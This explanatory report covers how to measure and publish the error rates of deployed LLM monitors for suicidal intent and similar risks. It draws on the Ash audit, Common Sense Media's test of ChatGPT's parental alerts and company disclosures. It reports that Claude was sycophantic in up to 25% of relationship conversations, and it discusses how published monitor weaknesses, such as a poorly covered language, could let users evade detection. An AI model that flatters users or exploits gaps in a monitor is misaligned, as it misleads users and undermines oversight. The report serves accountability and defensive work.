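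Random sampling is essential. Without it, the 1,200 labels in the worked example would prove only that between 101 and 98,901 of the 100,000 conversations are true cases, since any number of the 98,800 unread conversations could be true cases.

The developer also has to decide how many labels to give each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes dividing them in proportion to group size. For a monitor of rare behaviour, this would give far too few labels to the flagged conversations, which would get only 24 of the 1,200 in the worked example.

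*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the judge is much more reliable in some groups than in others and the reliable group is large. A monitor's traffic often meets both conditions, because most conversations are obviously harmless.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and that these 4,000 contain 80 of the 98 missed cases. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and a random 700 of the other unflagged conversations, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases is 59, compared with 98 if they read 1,000 drawn at random from all the unflagged conversations.

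Reviewers will most likely find no missed case among the 700 they read from the other 94,000 conversations, but the rule of three would still allow about 400 missed cases among those 94,000. A developer who reviewed only near misses would never learn about cases the monitor scored as clearly harmless, such as farewells that don't mention death.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most complete published audits of live conversations. It examines how well Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, responds to users with suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, Ash's developer.

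The chatbot Ash can direct users to crisis resources such as the 988 lifeline. A separate safety classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues added an LLM judge that read whole conversations and labelled each one for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They had refined the judge's prompt by comparing its labels with those of clinical psychologists.

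The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from each of September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The judge labelled each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. They recorded whether the user was at risk and, if so, whether Ash had provided crisis resources.

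In September, a flag in one of the four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December Stamatis and colleagues required flags in at least three runs. The new threshold may have lowered the judge's sensitivity, but the December reviews couldn't show whether it had, because psychologists no longer saw conversations with flags in only one or two runs.

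In the September reviews, none of the 318 conversations with one or two flags contained a user at risk who had received no crisis resources, which is somewhat reassuring. But the stricter threshold could still have missed cases. If Ash had given resources to a user at risk, the conversation would not count as a failure of the overall system, even though the judge would have missed it.

Across both months, the psychologists found three conversations in which a user at risk of self-harm received no crisis resources. They found no such conversations with users at risk of suicide. The three failures are 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge flagged. Neither figure is the share of at-risk users whom Ash failed. Both include only failures the audit could find, because the psychologists would never have seen a case that both the judge and the safety classifier missed.

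To look for such cases, Stamatis and colleagues also drew a random sample of 600 from the full 20,000 conversations. Clinicians labelled these without seeing the output of the judge or the safety classifier. Counting a conversation as flagged if the judge had flagged it in at least three runs, the results were:

| | Clinicians found a risk | Clinicians found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 6 | 5 |
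| Judge does not flag | 0 | 589 |

Sensitivity was 6 of 6, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. Specificity was 589 of 594, or 99.2%, with an exact interval from about 98% to 99.7%. Precision was 6 of 11, or 55%, with an interval from about 23% to 83%.

The sample was random and blinded, and it included unflagged conversations, so these figures are direct evidence of the judge's accuracy in use. But the sample contained so few true cases that the judge could be missing almost half of all true cases. At a base rate of 1%, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points would have required reading more than two thirds of the 20,000 conversations.

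In the 600 conversations, the clinicians found no user at risk who had gone without crisis resources. By the rule of three, such failures make up less than 0.5% of conversations. But 0.5% of 20,000 is 100 conversations, and the sample suggests that only about 200 of the 20,000 involved a user at risk. Ash could therefore have failed half of them without exceeding the bound. The three known failures would be about 1.5% of the 200. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not an estimate of sensitivity and that a sample of this size may miss rare but serious failures.

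The figures in the table describe the judge, which only the audit used. They do not show how accurate the safety classifier is, which decides whether users see the banner. They also can't show how much the judge's accuracy changed between calibration and use, because the supplementary note the paper cites for the calibration contains the judge's prompt but no agreement figures.

That prompt first states that the safety system may or may not have flagged the conversation, but later states that it had not. The judge labelled all 20,000 conversations, so the second statement was false for some of them and may have made the judge less likely to flag them.

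The users who agreed to share their data may also differ from those who did not, for example in how distressed they are or how much they trust the chatbot.

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash on four published sets of risky prompts and found far higher failure rates than in live conversations. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of its replies were harmful, several hundred times the live rate. But they ran these tests without the chatbot's safety classifier and used only risky prompts, while very few live conversations were risky, so the gap doesn't show that the test sets exaggerate the danger by that much.

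### Testing ChatGPT's parental alerts from outside

Outside researchers can rarely draw a random sample of a company's conversations, but they can talk to the chatbot themselves and see whether it reacts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) includes such a test. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the teenager's conversations suggest a high risk.

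The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. They then played four characters, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

Accounts that the testers had used for longer did produce some alerts. In several weeks of broader testing before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, testers sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. The account produced two alerts, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, and it produced two alerts within an hour of the testing on those topics.

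Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI disputed the findings, telling the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts. It has since added this to its help pages. According to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI argued that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, in which case the tests would not show whether the alerts work as designed.

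Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* (2026) adds that the testers had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. That confirmation doesn't settle the dispute, because a fully launched feature can still need three hours to start working on a newly linked account.

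Common Sense Media doesn't report how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and that number makes a large difference. If 13 had been and none produced an alert, the system probably alerts parents to fewer than about 21% of such conversations. If only 5 had been, the limit rises to 45%. Either result would be worrying for explicit disclosures.

The conclusion about account history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had more history, but the testers had also used them for weeks, so the three-hour delay was less likely to affect them. The accounts with alerts were also paid, while the new ones were free. To separate these explanations, testers could link new accounts a day in advance and give half a history of harmless conversations and half a history of sensitive ones. The three-hour rule also can't easily explain an alert that arrived three days late.

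Even a perfectly designed test of this kind would not measure the classifier's sensitivity. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. OpenAI also suggested that a technical problem may have delayed some alerts. A missing alert can mean that the classifier missed the disclosure, that a reviewer decided against an alert, that the review took too long or that the message was never sent. The test is still useful because parents care about the result of the whole process, but OpenAI would have to trace the test conversations through its own records to find out why an alert was missing.

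The test also doesn't measure how often parents receive false alerts, because all the conversations in it were serious. KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

### Measuring accuracy when privacy limits human review

People who talk to a chatbot about suicide may not expect a stranger to read the conversation. Some developers therefore allow no human review, as Phang and colleagues did for the 3 million ChatGPT conversations in their study. Others let staff read only flagged conversations, which protects most users' privacy but makes it impossible to measure sensitivity.

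The most direct solution is to ask users for permission, as in the Ash audit. To check whether the users who agree are typical, a developer can compare the share of conversations that the monitor flags among them with the share among other users, without anyone reading the conversations. If the monitor flags 4% of conversations from users who agreed and 2% from everyone else, the two groups differ. The developer can then weight the sample to match all users on score, language and conversation length. Weighting can't correct for differences that the developer doesn't measure, such as how willing people are to state their intentions.

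Removing names and other identifying details also protects users, but it can take away context that reviewers need. It may also prevent the company from helping if a reviewer finds someone in danger. Developers should decide before the review starts whether anyone will be able to identify and contact a user in an emergency.

A second model can reduce the number of conversations people need to read. In the Ash audit, psychologists mainly read conversations where the judge and the safety classifier disagreed. This finds missed cases efficiently, but the developer still needs a random sample of the conversations that neither system flagged.

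Outside experts can also label conversations inside a company's secure system, so that only the counts leave it. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that the head of the institute behind the ChatGPT test hopes OpenAI will share data with outside researchers. Researchers could calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision from only the four cells of a confusion matrix and the sampling weights, none of which contains a user's words.

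If a developer can't let anyone read unflagged conversations, staff can write test conversations and send them through the live system, as Common Sense Media did from outside. Unlike outside testers, staff can see at which stage an alert failed. They can also rerun the same conversations after every update to spot sudden drops in detection. But the sensitivity they measure applies only to the kinds of disclosure they thought to write.

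## What should be reported about a deployed monitor?

Outsiders can judge a monitor only if its developer publishes the error rates and explains how it measured them. AI companies now publish many studies based on LLM classifiers, on topics such as loneliness, emotional dependence and flattery. Most don't give readers enough information to estimate how often the classifiers are wrong.

### What AI companies publish about their classifiers

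Phang and colleagues released all the prompts for OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1, but they don't say how many labelled examples they had, how they settled on the prompts, or how often each classifier was wrong. In a controlled trial they classified messages one at a time, while on ChatGPT traffic they asked about each whole conversation in a single query. They don't say which version they checked against the labelled examples.

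A monitor's accuracy depends partly on how its classifiers are combined and how conversations are marked. Five broad classifiers, such as one for loneliness, ran on each conversation first, and a narrower classifier ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. If the broad classifier detects 80% of the relevant conversations and the narrower one detects 90% of those, the pair detects only 72%. In the trial, one flagged message marked the whole conversation, so long conversations had more chances of a false alarm. Phang and colleagues tested an adjustment for this and published the unadjusted figures. The adjustment lowered the results for the heaviest users relative to the others, although the overall pattern stayed similar.

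*Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts on public conversations until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. Three raters then practised on 11 conversations and labelled 100 that users had chosen to share, for instance by submitting feedback. Claude agreed with the raters on 93.9% of labels for whether the user wanted written content, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% for the type of emotional conversation.

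The 100 conversations came from a different source than the pilot data, so the earlier revisions should not have inflated these figures. But Anthropic gives no confidence intervals, and with about 100 conversations the 84.3% could be anywhere from 76% to 90%. It also doesn't report error rates for individual types, such as companionship, or how many of the 100 conversations were of each type. People who submit feedback may also have different conversations from the users in the main sample of 4.5 million.

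Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic revised the grader's prompts and checked a "small subset" of its labels by hand, but the post gives no error rates for the grader. If the grader found 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true rate would be about 5% overall, little more than half the reported figure, and about 24% for relationships, close to the reported figure.

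In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), LLM graders score a chatbot's replies to test prompts. Between the August 2025 model and the October one, the share of replies graded acceptable rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. OpenAI doesn't report how accurate the graders are. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection also lowered the August model's scores, which makes the improvement look larger.

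The table compares these publications with Microsoft's description of the system that labels Bing Chat conversations:

| Publication | How the company chose the classifier | Labelled set | Error rates per label | Intervals for accuracy | Check in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Not stated | Small internal set, size not stated | None | None | Results correlate with users' survey answers |
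| OpenAI, tests of GPT-5 | Not stated | None reported | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, support study | Revised prompts until agreement passed 80% | 100 conversations that users had shared | Raw agreement only | None | Real conversations, but not a random sample |
| Anthropic, guidance study | Revised prompts, number not stated | Small set that users had shared, size not stated | None in the post | None in the post | Real conversations, but not a random sample |
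| Microsoft | Adjusts prompts if labels differ from a baseline | None reported | None | None | Compares the distribution of labels |

None of the five gives sensitivity and specificity for a random sample of live conversations. The Ash audit is still a rare exception.

### What other studies of chat logs disclose

Some other studies publish enough detail for readers to see where their classifiers are weak. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that an LLM classifier matched the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of 560 labels. For two sensitive labels, two researchers also read every message the classifier had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%, 95% interval 76% to 91%) but 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%, 53% to 70%), a difference that the overall agreement figure doesn't show.

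The researchers then analyzed only the confirmed messages, which removed the false alarms but couldn't recover missed cases. The validation sample included only 10 randomly chosen messages per label, far too few to estimate how many cases the classifier had missed.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. On the labelled set, one annotator agreed with the classifier on 52% of conversations and the other on 39%. Weighting the results to match the mix of labels in the full dataset raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%, respectively. Each pair of figures accurately describes a different mix of conversations, so a report should say which mix it uses. The annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of labels (kappa 0.25), mainly because they treated conversations without a real task differently, such as those where the user only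 wrote "Hi". The 81% figure alone would not show that the definition of a completed task was unclear.

The rarest labels often get the least testing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations in which a chatbot may weaken users' ability to judge and act for themselves. One person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales, and the classifiers matched about 75% of these 350 ratings exactly. Signs that such harm had actually occurred were so rare that the researchers did "more limited validation" for them. But a small false-alarm rate matters most for rare labels.

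Researchers also reuse classifiers without testing them again. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) takes its prompts and categories from earlier research and reports no new validation, because that research had already validated them. Reusing them makes results easier to compare, but the classifier's accuracy may differ on new data. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the label "Expressing" in four other countries, its precision was only 0.35. Even a small check on the new conversations would be worthwhile.

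### What laws and reporting guidelines ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) comes closer than any other existing law to requiring companies to publish error rates. It requires online intermediaries, such as hosting services and social media platforms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Those that use automated tools must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

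These duties may not apply to a chatbot's suicide monitor. It is unclear whether a general chatbot counts as an intermediary service. The act's definition of content moderation also concerns illegal content and breaches of the provider's terms, and a user's expression of suicidal intent is usually neither. Article 15 does not specify which indicators to use, so a provider might publish only raw agreement.

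California's Senate Bill 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and must use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts. The law does not require error rates, so the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. An operator could report few referrals because few users were at risk, or because its monitor missed most of the users who were.

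Medical researchers have more detailed guidelines. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy that use AI, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers clinical prediction models. Under the STARD guidelines, researchers should publish a table of test results against the reference standard, give confidence intervals and say whether they fixed the threshold in advance. Under TRIPOD+AI, they should report results for important subgroups. Most of these recommendations would suit a monitor well, but both guidelines are for research papers and don't bind a company that runs a chatbot.

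Two checklists from 2026 deal with LLM judges. The one by Fiedler asks researchers to:

- state what they are estimating, and whether they corrected it for the judge's errors;
- treat the accuracy of one model and a comparison of models as separate tasks;
- describe the calibration labels and say whether several models share them;
- give confidence intervals and explain which sources of chance they cover;
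- publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J;
- publish the difference in J when comparing models;
- make a weaker claim when these figures are poor.

The last item discourages researchers from trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable result. But the list doesn't include how researchers chose the judge, although using the calibration labels to choose it would distort the corrected estimate.

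Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". Under it, developers would report kappa or a similar coefficient as the main figure, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders to measure position bias, run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, and test it on at least two benchmarks. If the judge's labels are very stable, they would also check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

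This protocol is useful for judges that compare two answers, but a monitor usually labels one conversation, so there is no pair to swap. It also requires neither a held-out set nor a live sample, so a judge could pass every step and still miss most true cases in live traffic. Developers should also repeat runs at the temperature they use in deployment. Anthropic runs its sentiment classifier at 0.2 so that a retry after a malformed response can give a different result.

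### A reporting form and an example

The following form combines the useful parts of these guidelines with the items they leave out. The example is an invented monitor for suicidal intent.

| What to report | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and unit | Error rates differ between messages, conversations and users | Finds users who express suicidal intent; gives one label per conversation |
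| Action on a flag | Determines how much harm each type of error does | Shows a crisis line; nobody reads the conversation or contacts the user |
| Version and threshold | A change to either can change the error rates | Named model version, prompt 12, one run at temperature 0, flags scores of 70 or more |
| Dates | Show whether the results cover the version now in use | Frozen on 4 May 2026, in use since 12 May, live sample from June |
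| Configurations tried | Help readers judge how much luck may have raised the selection score | 24, from six prompts, two models and two thresholds, after about ten informal drafts |
| Selection-set score, labelled as such | Describes the winner on the examples used to choose it | 188 of 200 (94%); clinicians wrote the conversations, and half were cases |
| Held-out score | Removes selection optimism | 182 of 200 (91%, interval 86% to 94%): 88 of 100 cases and 94 of 100 non-cases |
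| Human agreement | Shows whether experts apply the definition in the same way | Two clinicians agreed on 356 of 400 flagged live conversations (89%, kappa 0.77) |
| Live precision | Shows how many alarms are correct | 160 of 400 flagged conversations (40%, interval 35% to 45%) |
| Live sensitivity | Shows how many cases the monitor finds | About 80% (interval 65% to 92%), based on 6 missed cases in 6,000 unflagged conversations |
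| Live specificity | Determines how false alarms affect estimates of how common the behaviour is | 99.4% (interval 99.3% to 99.5%) |
| Base rate | Lets readers see how precision would change elsewhere | 0.5% of conversations (interval 0.4% to 0.6%) |
| Results by language and user group | An average can hide poor results for a small group | Precision 44% in English (132 of 300) and 28% in Spanish (28 of 100); too few missed cases to compare sensitivity; no data on age |
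| Triggers for revalidation | Old results may not describe a changed system | Any change to the model, prompt, threshold, definition or chatbot; a flagged share outside 0.8% to 1.2% for a week; six months since the last test |

In live use in June, the monitor flagged 4,000 of 400,000 conversations. Clinicians read a random 400 of the flagged conversations and confirmed 160, which implies about 1,600 true cases among all 4,000. They also read a random 6,000 of the 396,000 unflagged conversations and found 6 missed cases, which implies about 396 missed cases in total. The monitor therefore found about 1,600 of 1,996 true cases.

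A company might summarize this monitor as "the classifier agrees with experts 94% of the time". It should instead write:

> In June 2026, the monitor flagged about 80% of conversations in which users expressed suicidal intent (95% interval 65% to 92%), and about 40% of its alerts were correct (35% to 45%). These estimates are based on clinicians' reviews of 6,400 sampled live conversations.

Reporting raw agreement on live traffic instead of the 94% would not help, because this monitor would score 99.3% and one that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

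The form should include the counts because small groups can produce large differences by chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested a classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use, with about 50 conversations per country. Its accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence that the classifier works better in India. The Spanish result in the example is stronger because the intervals for precision in the two languages don't overlap. It could still reflect a lower base rate among Spanish speakers, so the developer should check specificity in each language before attributing the result to the classifier.

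### What to publish without live labels

Some developers will have only the score they used to choose the classifier. They can still publish it, as long as they say what it is and what evidence is missing. For the invented monitor, the statement could be:

> We chose this configuration from 24 because it agreed with clinicians' labels most often (94%) on 200 test conversations. That score is probably too high, because we used the same conversations to choose the configuration. We have not measured how many true cases the monitor misses in live conversations, or how many of its alerts are false.

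If there is a held-out score, the developer should put it first and remove the sentence about the score being too high, but keep the one about live conversations.

The developer can also publish the share of live conversations that the monitor flags, which requires no human review. If true cases are rare, a monitor that flags 1% of traffic must have a live specificity of at least about 99%, well above the 94% on the held-out set. But the flagged share doesn't measure how many cases the monitor misses, and it is compatible with almost any precision.

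Filling the gap by combining the test results with a guessed base rate would be risky. With 88% sensitivity, 94% specificity and a base rate of 0.5%, the predicted precision is only 7%, compared with 40% in the live sample. The prediction is too low because the clinicians had included many harmless conversations that looked like true cases. Such calculations can help plan a live sample, but the developer should present them as scenarios, not as measured accuracy.

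### Objections to publishing this much

Labeling only the flagged conversations is enough to estimate precision when there isn't time to label the whole sample. At two minutes per conversation, reading the 400 flagged conversations takes about 13 hours. Reading all 6,400 sampled conversations once takes about 213 hours, most of it spent measuring sensitivity, and second opinions add to that.

A small developer can review fewer unflagged conversations and publish a wider interval. If clinicians read 1,000 of them and found no missed cases, the developer could claim a sensitivity of at least about 57%. This is much less impressive than "94% agreement", but it lets readers see how little the developer knows about missed cases. A company that can't afford even this can publish the statement without live labels. Cost is a good reason for a smaller sample, but it doesn't justify presenting a selection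 score as accuracy in use.

The most serious objection to reviewing live conversations is that it invades users' privacy, especially when the conversations are about suicide. A company could ask randomly chosen users whether reviewers may read one of their conversations, and publish how many agreed.

Outside researchers can sometimes study conversations without seeing the text. Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, each study about 250,000 conversations using a privacy-preserving tool. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results only for user privacy, dangerous information, its own confidential information and accuracy. This is a promising model for independent access, but automated analysis can't replace human labels for measuring a classifier's errors. If privacy rules out human review, the company should say that it has not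 measured sensitivity.

**Publishing details about a monitor can help people evade it, depending on what it looks for.** Phang and colleagues and Anthropic published full prompts for classifiers that only produce statistics, because users have little reason to evade them. People who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack have a reason to evade a monitor. If a company announced that its monitor missed 60% of such requests in one language, they could switch to that language.

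For such monitors, a company can publish overall error rates and give the prompt, the threshold and the languages where the monitor performs worst only to an auditor or regulator. An attacker can use overall sensitivity to estimate their chance of success, but not to improve it. The number of configurations tried, the selection score and the dates are even less useful to them. The risk of evasion therefore justifies withholding only a few of the items on the form.

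**The public will misunderstand the figures.** A journalist might write that 60% of a company's suicide alerts are false without mentioning that an alert only displays a phone number. Companies can reduce this risk by using whole numbers and stating what an alert does: "Of every 10 times we showed a crisis line, about 4 were to users who had expressed suicidal intent. We missed about 2 of every 10 conversations in which a user expressed suicidal intent." Readers are also likely to misread "94% agreement" as meaning that 94% of alerts are correct.

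Companies that check their monitors carefully may also look worse than those that don't. A company that reviews unflagged conversations will find cases its monitor missed, while one that never reviews them can truthfully report that it knows of none. Regulators could address this by requiring every company to use the same sampling method. Until then, journalists and researchers should not treat a missing sensitivity figure as a sign that the monitor works.

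### Matching the evidence to the use

A classifier that helps a product team explore common topics doesn't need the same evidence as one that reports users to their parents. The following minimum requirements would be reasonable:

| Use | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploring topics, with no action and no published percentages | Selection or held-out score, labelled as such, and a human check of a few dozen random flags |
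| Publishing how common a behaviour is | Live sensitivity and specificity, and a corrected estimate with an interval that covers classifier errors; or an estimate from human labels alone |
| Showing a crisis line or a warning | Live precision and sensitivity, repeated after every change |
| Contacting a parent or the police, or suspending an account | The full form, results for each affected group, accuracy after human review and an independent check |

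Researchers who publish only comparisons between groups need as much evidence as those who publish percentages, because the classifier's error rates can differ between the groups.

For the most serious actions, a developer should report the accuracy of the whole process as well as the classifier's. If the invented monitor contacted parents automatically, it would have sent 2,400 false alerts in June. If staff first read every flagged conversation and rejected 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true cases, the company would send 1,760 alerts, of which 1,520, or 86%, would be correct. But the process would find only 76% of true cases instead of 80%, and any delay from the review could matter to a user in immediate danger. Parents would need to know how many alerts are correct, how many cases the process misses and how long an alert takes.
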